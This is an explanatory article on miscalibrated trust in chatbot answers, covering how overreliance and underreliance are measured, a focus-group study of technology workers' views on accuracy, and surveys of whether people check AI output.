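# Miscalibrated Trust in Generative AI Answers and Developers' Responsibility for Accuracy

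## What is miscalibrated trust, and how is it measured?

Trust in a generative AI system is miscalibrated when it is higher than the system's actual reliability warrants, as when a person believes a chatbot's wrong answers, or lower, as when a person rejects its right ones. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem for decades in cockpits and control rooms, where people had to decide whether to leave a task to an automatic system or take it over. It now also affects anyone who asks a chatbot about a symptom, a contract or a piece of code. The consequences of a wrong answer depend partly on the developer, the company or person that trains the model or builds a product on it; the deployer, the organisation, often an employer, that puts the product to use; and the user, who reads the answer and acts on it.

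A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It produces an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts false output among the side effects of this design. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) explains that training optimises the probability of a sequence of tokens, and a probable sequence need not be true. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

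Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as sound content, which makes hallucinations hard to recognize from their wording. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. A model can also abstain, or decline to answer because it does not know, and some models state how confident they are. Model calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. It is a property of the model, and a user's trust can be badly miscalibrated even when the model's own confidence is accurate.

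### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a person's belief that a system's answers are right, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is whether the person uses, changes or rejects an answer. The distinction matters because a wrong answer is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, but it does no damage until somebody acts on it.

The standard account is Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004). Its cases include pilots who left the autopilot in charge while it crashed an Airbus A320, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, and paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, which is a little broader than a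 belief about answers. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse case, in which a customer does not trust the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

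Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a system does some things very well and others very badly, but the user's trust barely changes between them. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Someone who trusts a chatbot to fix grammar but not to cite case law has highly specific trust.

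The trust people report only roughly predicts their behaviour. In an experiment with an AI fact-checker, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the system and how often they followed its advice, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. *PaperTrail* (2026) measured reliance on a model's answers about scholarly papers by how little people edited the text. Reliance rose with trust when people used an ordinary interface (a correlation of 0.57), but the correlation was not significant when the interface showed each claim beside its evidence. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics and rated its trustworthiness low, but still relied on it heavily.

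Part of the trouble may be what people mean when they report a level of trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, one of whom trusted ChatGPT's information 100% where a mistake would not matter, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". The chance that an answer is true does not depend on what the reader needs it for, so this person seems to be using "trust" to mean a threshold for acting, which is closer to reliance.

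Even better questionnaires can't show on their own whether someone's trust is well calibrated. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, describes a validated 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The review still concludes that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgement. A score of six out of seven is sensible only if the system is trustworthy enough to warrant it.

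### Counting accepted and rejected answers

Researchers can measure reliance directly if they know which answers were right. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu describe the usual grid, in which the AI's output is correct or incorrect and the user accepts or rejects it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and its rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a right answer, and its rate is the share of right answers rejected. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

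Suppose a worker asks a chatbot 100 questions and 80 of the answers are right. She accepts 72 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Her underreliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and her overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The 14 wrong answers she accepted are also 14% of all her decisions and about 16% of the 86 answers she accepted. A report could give 70%, 14% or 16% as the rate at which she accepts wrong answers, so it matters which denominator it uses.

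She made the right call 78 times (72 acceptances and 6 rejections). Had she accepted everything without reading it, she would have been right 80 times. Her scrutiny caught six errors, but she also rejected eight good answers. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the stakes, since one invented case in a court filing can do more harm than eight needless trips to the library. A single accuracy score ignores those stakes, so she would rank below someone who accepted every answer unread.

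Now suppose a colleague gives every answer exactly 80% trust. This is right on average, because 80 answers in 100 are correct. In Lee and See's terms, the colleague's trust has perfect calibration but no resolution, so it gives no reason to reject one answer over another. If the colleague accepts everything, underreliance is 0% and overreliance is 100%. If the colleague instead rejects a fifth of the answers at random to match the 80%, they would be expected to reject 16 right answers in order to catch 4 wrong ones. The colleague knows how many answers are right on average but lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

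Schemmer and colleagues separate random errors, which have no pattern a person could notice, from systematic ones. If every error were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it otherwise. Discrimination, or telling correct answers from incorrect ones, becomes possible when something in the question or the answer indicates an error. Verification, which means checking the answer against a source, a test or an expert before using it, can reveal an error that a person would not notice by reading alone.

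An overall score for appropriate reliance can also improve without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. When advice is right more often than not, anything that makes people more likely to follow it, whether or not it is right, will raise the overall score.

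Some researchers object to grading decisions by hindsight. Passi and colleagues use an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and has an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible, but if the AI happens to be wrong, the decision still counts as overreliance under an outcome-graded definition. Under a strategy-graded definition, all that matters is whether the AI was the better bet beforehand. That seems fairer to the person, but it would also excuse the colleague who accepts all 100 answers, unless somebody could show that the 20 bad ones were recognisable.

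### Answering first, then seeing the advice

Acceptance has a further weakness as a measure. A worker who accepts a right answer may have known it already, in which case the AI has changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. They set aside every case in which person and AI agreed at the start and calculate two ratios from the rest:

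- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge would score 1 on each. The example of the worker with 100 questions shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no, she wrote down her own answers beforehand, and the results were as shown below.

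| Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Cases | Accept/reject count | Two-step measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate | Rightly switched |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Underreliance | Wrongly held firm |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Rightly held firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Wrongly switched |
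| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Left out |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 6 out of 10, also 60%. By the simple count she rejected only 10% of right answers, but she rejected 40% of those that could have corrected her mistakes. Her overreliance falls from 70% by the simple count to 40% by the relative measure, because in ten of the fourteen cases where she accepted a wrong answer, she would have been wrong without the AI.

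Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right 86% of the time overall, but the researchers picked the 16 test reviews so that it was right on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that most influenced the verdict highlighted. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and relative self-reliance changed little (71.9% without highlighting, 69.5% with it).

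Only two verdicts were possible, so participants who did not keep their own must have switched to the AI's. The group without highlighting switched in 28.1% of the cases where switching was a mistake and 29.6% of the cases where it was correct. They were almost equally reluctant to change their minds either way, although the researchers read the 71.9% of cases in which they rejected wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it. With highlighting, the rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, which does suggest some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The trust questionnaire did not show this difference, as the two groups' average ratings were 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

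Reading the two ratios together helps distinguish skill in judging the AI's advice from a general tendency to follow it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown explanations with examples correctly switched to the AI's answer more often than people shown lists of important features, but they also kept their own correct answers less often. One weakness of the ratios is that each person's score is based on a different set of cases. A strong participant is seldom wrong where the AI is right, and those few cases are probably hard. The study found that participants' ability affected how much the AI's advice changed their accuracy, and it also analysed the reliance of stronger and weaker participants separately.

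Researchers have not settled on one way to measure miscalibrated trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simple accept-or-reject view, ten used the two ratios, and two measured whether the AI's influence had left people better or worse off. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so there is more evidence about people accepting bad advice than about people rejecting good advice.

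### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not distinguish between following the AI at the wrong overall rate and failing to tell cases apart. This can lead to contradictory conclusions. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet when researchers look for the source of the loss, they find people accepting its wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should follow it less.

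They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The worker disagreed with the chatbot 30 times (the four middle rows of the table) and went with it 16 times, a reliance level of 53%. To find out what her choices cost, the method compares four scores. Counting one point for each right final answer, they come out like this:

- Her actual score, B, is 78.
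- The baseline is the better of always following the AI (80) and always keeping her own answer (70), so 80.
- The benchmark, R, is what an ideal decision-maker would score by choosing the better answer in every disagreement. That is 90, since in ten cases both answers were wrong.
- The constrained benchmark, Rm, is what an ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the worker did, 16 times, but could pick the best 16 occasions. That is 86.

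The 10-point gap between benchmark and baseline is the most that combining person and AI could add, and both losses are measured as fractions of it. Reliance loss is (R − Rm) divided by the gap, or (90 − 86)/10 = 0.4. Discrimination loss is (Rm − B) divided by the gap, or (86 − 78)/10 = 0.8. The worker therefore lost twice as much by following the AI on the wrong occasions as by following it at the wrong rate. The ideal decision-maker would have gone with the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%, so by this definition the worker *under*-relies on the AI, although she accepted 70% of its wrong answers. Advising her to be more sceptical of all the AI's answers would make her results worse.

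Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In that experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis showed that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

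In the worker's case, the benchmark assumes that somebody could have recognised every wrong answer. That may be false, and some of her discrimination loss may be impossible to recover. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, which treats every observed case as fully knowable, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases and lets the ideal decision-maker know only what holds for each group. Their conclusions held under both bounds. The method also needs a first answer from the person, a known truth and an agreed payoff, and often none of these is available when people use chatbots.

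### Why chatbots are harder to measure

Most of these measures were developed for systems that give one verdict on one case, such as whether a review is fake or a defendant will reoffend. Ibrahim and colleagues list the common ones. Agreement is how often people's final answer matches the AI's. Switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. Weight of advice is how far people move towards the AI's answer on a numerical scale. For example, someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. All three measures require a discrete piece of advice, and agreement and switch fraction can show whether reliance was appropriate only if the correct answer is known.

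Reliance on a chatbot's answers is hard to measure. One answer may contain both a sound argument and a false date, and the reader may accept either and reject the other. When a user wants help choosing between two options, a model may argue for both, or recommend one with reservations. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who adopts the model's reasoning but chooses the other option has relied on it. Conversations make measurement harder, because an early suggestion can still shape the user's questions long after its influence can be traced. And much of what people ask about, such as careers or relationships, has no correct answer against which to score their reliance.

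The two-step procedure fits this kind of use poorly. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, but people often turn to a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or online crowd workers, and about half of the studies acknowledged that the tasks had little to do with what participants knew or had at stake.

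One substitute is to plant plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and measure how much of it reaches users' final work. Liu and colleagues measured overreliance this way in 77 people, who were asked to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They also logged clicks, scrolling and keystrokes. People who relied too much tended to skip the instructions and paste whole sections, and some accepted the false material even after hesitating and asking the chatbot about it. The researchers encouraged overreliance by telling people to use the chatbot and setting time limits that made it hard to finish without one, so the patterns of behaviour are more informative than the amount of overreliance.

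Ibrahim and colleagues propose further measures, including how much of a model's text survives into the final draft, whether users open the sources, and whether users reach their goal, which may need to be checked days or weeks later. The last measure can be used for questions that have no right answer, but it brings back the problem of hindsight. Under their proposed definition, a person who follows sound career advice but doesn't get the job has overrelied.

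Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting and show what users type next. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that these records leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. For example, the record is the same whether a user closes the window to check an answer elsewhere or to send it to a client.

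## What do technology workers say about trusting chatbots and improving them?

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports what 30 technology workers in the United States said in focus groups. These moderated small-group discussions can bring out beliefs that records of people's conversations with a chatbot do not show. All four researchers did the work at Google Research, part of a company that develops chatbots. They mainly wanted to know what makes AI seem human and what hazards this creates, one of which was miscalibrated trust. When discussing trust, the workers said that they mistrusted the systems as users and felt responsible, as developers, for making them more accurate.

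### The focus groups

A recruiting firm found the 30 participants: seven product managers, six machine-learning engineers, six user-experience designers or researchers, five technical writers or content strategists, three policy analysts, and three communications or public-relations managers. Eleven worked for organisations with at least 5,000 employees and nine for organisations with fewer than 200. Only four worked on training models, and another five belonged to organisations that offered their own generative AI products. The researchers also sought people who only used such tools at work, or whose colleagues and customers did. Few of the participants could therefore change how a model answers.

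The seven online sessions took place in October and November 2023 and lasted about two hours each. The first mixed the job functions, but the conversation strayed to subjects such as regulation abroad, so each later session brought together people who did the same kind of work. Moderators opened with examples of things that people might call humanlike, from a pet rock to Apple's voice assistant Siri. They also showed the same GPT model reached through computer code and through ChatGPT's chat window. Then they presented six statements, or "provocations", which in substance were:

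1. Generative AI is humanlike in a fundamentally different way from older technologies such as Siri.
2. The spread of humanlike generative AI has made my job easier.
3. In my work, it brings more risks than other technologies do, or new ones.
4. I am confident that I know what to consider when making decisions about it.
5. My work has clear guidelines on how to design, assess or think about humanlikeness.
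6. Humanlike generative AI will change the future of my work.

Participants voted on each statement before discussing it, and they could accept both the statement and its opposite, or neither. The researchers oversimplified the statements on purpose to get people talking, so the votes are not an opinion poll. None of the six statements mentions trust, accuracy, or who is to blame for a wrong answer. Participants brought up trust in discussion, but the moderators had partly prompted them by mentioning overtrust and misinformation in the introduction as risks that the media often discuss.

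The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with codes. They took their first codes for humanlikeness from earlier literature and drew the codes for hazards and workers' reactions from the transcripts. All four researchers coded the same two transcripts and agreed on a shared codebook, then two of them coded each transcript. They sorted the quotations by theme and job role. This method works well for identifying kinds of concern, but it can't show how common each one is. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that people in focus groups tend to voice socially acceptable opinions and that one speaker can dominate. Calls to make systems more accurate may partly reflect this tendency, since fellow engineers are likely to approve of them.

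### Humanlike features and the hazards they create

The workers did not agree on what "humanlike" meant. Some applied it to back-and-forth conversation, some to software that understands ordinary language, and some to fluent text. One product manager applied it to a Tesla because the car drives itself. The researchers use "humanlikeness" for design choices that imitate human characteristics or behaviour, and "anthropomorphism" for the mental process of attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. Either can occur without the other. People see a sad face in a car's headlights even though nobody designed them to look sad, and a user may chat with a humanlike program without thinking of it as a person.

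From the discussions the researchers drew six hazards:

- Extra labour. Engineers had no usable guidelines for humanlike features, and policy analysts found that old advice for spotting scammers, such as looking for typos, no longer worked.
- Miscalibrated trust.
- Believability. People may mistake AI-generated material for human work, which helps fraudsters.
- Worse user experience and social contact. A participant in a remote study had asked one user-experience researcher whether she was an AI, and she now had to prove that she was a person before people would open up to her.
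- Uneven AI literacy. An engineer feared that people would think a system "much smarter or more intuitive than it actually is".
- Replacement of workers. Communications staff worried most about this, and one of them also feared that students who use AI to write their papers would never learn to write.

Díaz and colleagues map how humanlike features can lead to harm. In their account, these features create hazards. Anthropomorphism is one such hazard and can interact with the others, and any of them may or may not end in harm. They reject the common view that humanlikeness and anthropomorphism are the same thing and lead directly to harm. On their account, a reader can believe a wrong answer simply because it is well written, without imagining a person behind it, so reminding that reader that the chatbot is only a machine would not address the cause.

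The map also affects what developers can do. Anthropomorphism happens in the user's mind, so developers can't adjust it directly, but they can change a particular feature, a model's capabilities or the rules for using it. The researchers advise against simply making systems less humanlike, since that may remove what makes them useful. For example, making a Tesla less humanlike in the product manager's sense would mean removing its ability to drive itself.

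The links in the map come from what people said and need testing. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested one of them in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, which shares an author with the focus-group study. In their second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries talked to one of four versions of a chatbot about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name and icon, varied its response time, wrote informally, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest version had a robot icon and wrote in a factual, neutral style.

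People rated the most humanlike version as more human, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but they did not trust it more. In a game with a real reward, they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to the two versions, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Their ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change significantly either, which may explain why their trust didn't increase. The results varied by country. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after using a more humanlike version, while Japanese participants reported less after using one of the more humanlike versions. These differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

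This is evidence against the idea that a name, an emoji and a friendly manner generally make people trust a chatbot more. It has little bearing on the technology workers' main complaint, that fluent language hides errors, because every version in the experiment ran on the same model, GPT-4o, and even the plainest wrote fluently. The experiment also measured how many points people would entrust to a chatbot after a few minutes of small talk, not whether they would accept a wrong answer from it.

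### Miscalibrated trust as the workers described it

The complaint about fluent language came from a content manager at an online sales company. The manager said the chatbot "just answers like a person", which made it intuitive to use but made its errors harder to detect. The answer sounds good, and "if you're not careful you just run with it". In one case an AI tool suggested a blog article on how to clean a microwave's filter, which sounds sensible, but the manager said such filters can't be cleaned and have to be thrown away.

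Fluency harms what Lee and See call resolution, because readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones by the quality of the writing. Visible mistakes may not help much either. The same manager noticed that ChatGPT made certain comma errors that people often make, and felt that these made it seem more human.

Engineers said that other people trusted humanlike systems more than the engineers themselves did. They were hesitant because they had experience evaluating models' errors. One still used Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, websites where people answer each other's technical questions, "for 99% of my error tracking", explaining, "Because I trust it." The difference in trust is the engineers' own impression. Nobody measured how much they or anyone else trusted the systems, and the engineers may have overestimated other people's trust.

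It is also unclear whether this engineer's caution was well calibrated. That depends on how often the chatbots of 2023 were right about the errors in question, since someone who rarely asks a chatbot also misses its correct answers. The remark is also dated, because participants were talking mostly about ChatGPT and Bard (now Gemini), and OpenAI and Google have long since replaced the models behind them. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents said they asked AI for answers and 64% visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% visited it more to check the source of an AI's answer. The most common reply about trust in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from 48%, was that they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it.

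The workers feared that children would be especially likely to trust a humanlike system too much. Another engineer expressed the sense of responsibility most clearly, saying it was "to better train the AI and not obviously blame the children for misinterpretations". A user-experience worker whose products had no public users called that "a blessing in disguise", but still felt obliged to help the people who did use them understand how the system had reached its conclusion.

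Díaz and colleagues write that the hazard combined the workers' mistrust as users with the responsibility they felt, as developers of products and models, to improve accuracy. That sentence summarizes the discussions as a whole. The engineer who preferred Stack Overflow and the engineer who wanted to train the AI better were different people, so the summary doesn't show that most of the 30 participants held both views. It also isn't a survey result showing that technology workers in general blame AI companies for wrong answers. Nobody asked the participants to apportion blame, and someone can feel a duty to improve a system without being morally or legally answerable for what a user does with it.

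### What engineers, policy analysts and communications staff noticed

Engineers paid most attention to whether the output was correct. One described Linux code from an AI that would have been "horribly dangerous to the system" if executed, and concluded that "the accuracy is so much more important than the humanlike aspect of it". The researchers suggest that engineers often assess factual accuracy as part of their job and so tend to treat humanlikeness as one component of a model's quality.

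Policy analysts were more concerned with fraud. Just three of them supplied 27 of the 35 coded quotations that explicitly linked a hazard to abuse or fraud. Three people can produce many quotations in two hours of talking about their work, so the count reflects what was on their minds but is weak evidence about policy analysts in general. One of the three had worked for a transport start-up that was targeted by fraudsters using AI to make realistic identity documents. She could not keep up with the volume without also flagging genuine documents as fake, and she left the job partly for that reason.

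Higher factual accuracy would not have helped her. The forged documents worked because they looked right, and a more capable model might make better ones. The people at risk of being deceived weren't using the AI, and they might trust a forgery or distrust a real document. The researcher who had to prove that she was human faced similar distrust.

Like the engineers, communications staff and content writers cared about accuracy, and they talked about hallucinations and factual errors more than any other hazard. They worried about plagiarism and their employer's reputation, whereas the engineer worried about damage to a computer. The content manager feared that readers who found bad tips on the company's blog would stop taking it seriously. Those readers would find it harder than a chatbot's user to judge a tip, because they might not know that AI had suggested it and so would have no reason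 to be especially cautious.

### How mistrust and responsibility might affect users

The study did not follow its participants back to work, and confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from recording specific product decisions and their effects. Any claim about how this combination of mistrust and responsibility affects the hazard is therefore an inference.

Coming across a dangerous command probably helps an engineer improve a chatbot, because it gives them a strong motive to prevent the next one and a concrete case to test. However, the person who finds a fault often can't fix it. As Díaz and colleagues point out, one organisation may train a model while another builds a product on it, and information passes poorly between them. A product engineer can report the dangerous command or add a confirmation step before any command runs, but can't retrain somebody else's model. A fix also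 may not last. One engineer at a small company noted that guidelines written for one version of a model may no longer apply to the next.

People who see the problem as one of accuracy may treat accuracy as the whole cure. The researchers observe that engineers do most of the work of designing and running AI evaluations, so the people who decide what to measure may overlook hazards that other workers notice. A team that counts only right answers could meet its target without checking whether users can recognise the wrong ones that remain. The focus groups can't show whether greater accuracy would be enough, and they only partly support the worry about engineers. One engineer's remedy was better training, but the engineer who put accuracy first also called the humanlike side of AI misleading, which is a complaint about design.

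The engineers' caution may also fail to reach the people who need it. An ordinary user reading a fluent reply lacks the experience of someone who has spent months evaluating a model's errors. One technical writer in the study had learned from engineers about risks in her own use of AI, and said there were many issues that "I wouldn't even think about watching for". She seems to have picked this up informally, and several participants had no official source for such knowledge. A content strategist joined a company where colleagues were already using ChatGPT to write for its website with "no guidelines at all", and a public-relations worker's employer had "no policy whatsoever". Another technical writer said that the ability to fact-check AI had become a job qualification, but a communications worker who was grateful for her large quality-control team pointed out that "not everybody has the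 ability and the time to check things".

Later evidence from one AI developer suggests that builders' caution can change form as they use AI more. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using the company's model, Claude, in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. They may have understood that phrase differently, some as no checking at all and others as light oversight. They tended to hand over tasks whose results were easy to check or where a mistake would do little harm. One compared coming to trust Claude to learning to rely on Google Maps, first on unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. This is a company's account of its own staff, who were using models it has since replaced, but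 it describes a more selective approach than the engineer's habit of going to Stack Overflow for nearly everything.

This kind of selective caution depends on expertise. A security engineer at Anthropic described a solution Claude proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", and the company notes that only someone with judgement and experience would have recognised the danger.

Engineers may review AI-written code carefully yet still consult a model without much caution. Most of the software engineers surveyed for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) rejected deploying AI-written code without review, but many turned to a model before consulting documentation or colleagues. Anthropic found the same shift among its staff, one of whom said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." If engineers learn about a model's failures mainly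 by talking to colleagues, they will have fewer chances to learn as these conversations become less common.

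## Do people who distrust chatbots check their answers?

The engineers in the focus groups were wary of chatbots because they had seen models fail at work. Most Americans now also know that chatbots make mistakes. In surveys, people commonly say they check some answers, especially those that matter or look wrong, and use others unchecked. Some people who say they don't trust AI still use unchecked answers.

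### Awareness of errors

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the population in age, gender, race, region and household income. Of those surveyed, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Only 11% found its results very trustworthy, but more people called them trustworthy than untrustworthy.

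People who used generative AI and people who didn't were about equally likely to say that it often makes mistakes. People who knew about the errors didn't necessarily have low trust in it. Compared with people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, those very familiar with it had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often errs and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results highly, though the second estimate is imprecise. Both figures are adjusted for how much people used AI and how excited, concerned or positive they were about it. Someone who uses a chatbot a lot may have seen many wrong answers but many more right ones.

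### How many people say they check

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 usable replies, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% described checking rarely or never. Only 13% said "always". Another 28% amounted to a plain "yes", with no indication of how often.

The 75% is a share of only the usable replies. It represents 669 people, or 45% of the 1,503 surveyed. Only about 950 of those surveyed used generative AI at all. The question came after two others about AI's mistakes, which may have made people reluctant to admit they don't check.

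Ryser and colleagues asked a similar question of 187 language model users, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always verify answers, 51% said it depends on the situation and 11% said they never do. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, so these shares may not hold for the wider public. Some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying on AI-written summaries without question. They may not have thought summaries needed checking, although a summary can misreport the original.

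The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The University of Melbourne ran the study with funding from KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

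| Survey | Who answered | What the researchers asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 people in the United States | Whether they check results, in their own words | At least sometimes 75%, rarely or never 24% |
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | Whether they verify what they receive | Always 38%, depending on the situation 51%, never 11% |
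| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | How often they have relied on output without evaluating it | Never 34%, rarely 24%, sometimes or more often 42% |

The results are compatible, although they seem to show that most Americans check and most employees worldwide don't. A worker who verifies four answers out of five could truthfully say that she checks (as 75% did), that it depends on the situation (51%), and that she has relied on output without evaluating it (66%).

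The 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never", from people who had rarely done it to people who did it all the time. People who cite the figure tend to leave this out. Ryser and colleagues, for instance, cite it as the share of employees who trust a model's output without checking it, which makes it sound like a habit. Elsewhere in the survey, about half of employees said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always, which included verifying its accuracy before using it.

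The wording of the American figure changed in a similar way. KPMG's press release *The American Trust in AI Paradox* (2025) reports that 58% of US workers admit to relying on AI "without properly evaluating the outcomes". The University of Melbourne and KPMG's US summary sheet, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the same 58% as having relied on output "without evaluating its accuracy". The word "properly" matters because a worker who skimmed an answer has evaluated it, but perhaps not properly. The item in the global report refers only to evaluating the information, without mentioning "properly" or "accuracy". If the researchers counted American answers the same way as the global ones, the 58% also includes people who had only rarely relied on AI without evaluating its output. The US sample was 1,019 people, not all of them workers.

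All these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that employees under-reported careless use even though the survey was anonymous, and the same wish to look responsible could lead people to exaggerate how often they check. No one compared the replies with a record of what people did, so the surveys can't show how many answers a person checked or whether the checks found any errors. People also can't report errors they never noticed. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 14% were unsure whether they had come across a hallucination.

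### Does distrust lead to checking?

Many of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check AI's answers because they know it makes mistakes or because they don't trust it. Several had learned this from experience. One wrote, "I have been given references that didn't exist." Trust was also a common reason for not checking. One person saw no need "because it has access to the entire internet", and another had checked at first but stopped after using AI for a long time.

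Someone who stops checking a chatbot's answers may have learned that they were reliable. But that person also stops finding the errors that checking would reveal, so their trust can keep growing even if the answers get worse.

People's explanations of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than a comparison between those who trust AI and those who don't. Gillespie and colleagues provide a rough comparison. Employees who were under 35, had high incomes or had training in AI were more likely to trust AI at work. They also reported more complacent or inappropriate use, even after the researchers controlled for how often they used AI. Among employees with AI training, 63% reported such use, compared with 46% of those without.

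This suggests that people who trust AI less are somewhat more careful with it, but the evidence is weak. Age and training explained only about 3% to 4% of the variation. The measure of complacent use also included uploading company data and hiding the use of AI, neither of which concerns whether an answer is right. And employees with AI training were more likely to say that they regularly engage critically with AI (53%, compared with 40% of those without training), so they apparently checked more but also had more lapses.

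The results for students suggest that trust isn't the only thing that affects whether people check AI output. Students were about as likely to trust AI for their studies (53%) as employees were to trust it at work (52%), but 76% of the students who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, compared with 66% of employees. Students also used AI more often, so they had more chances to skip a check.

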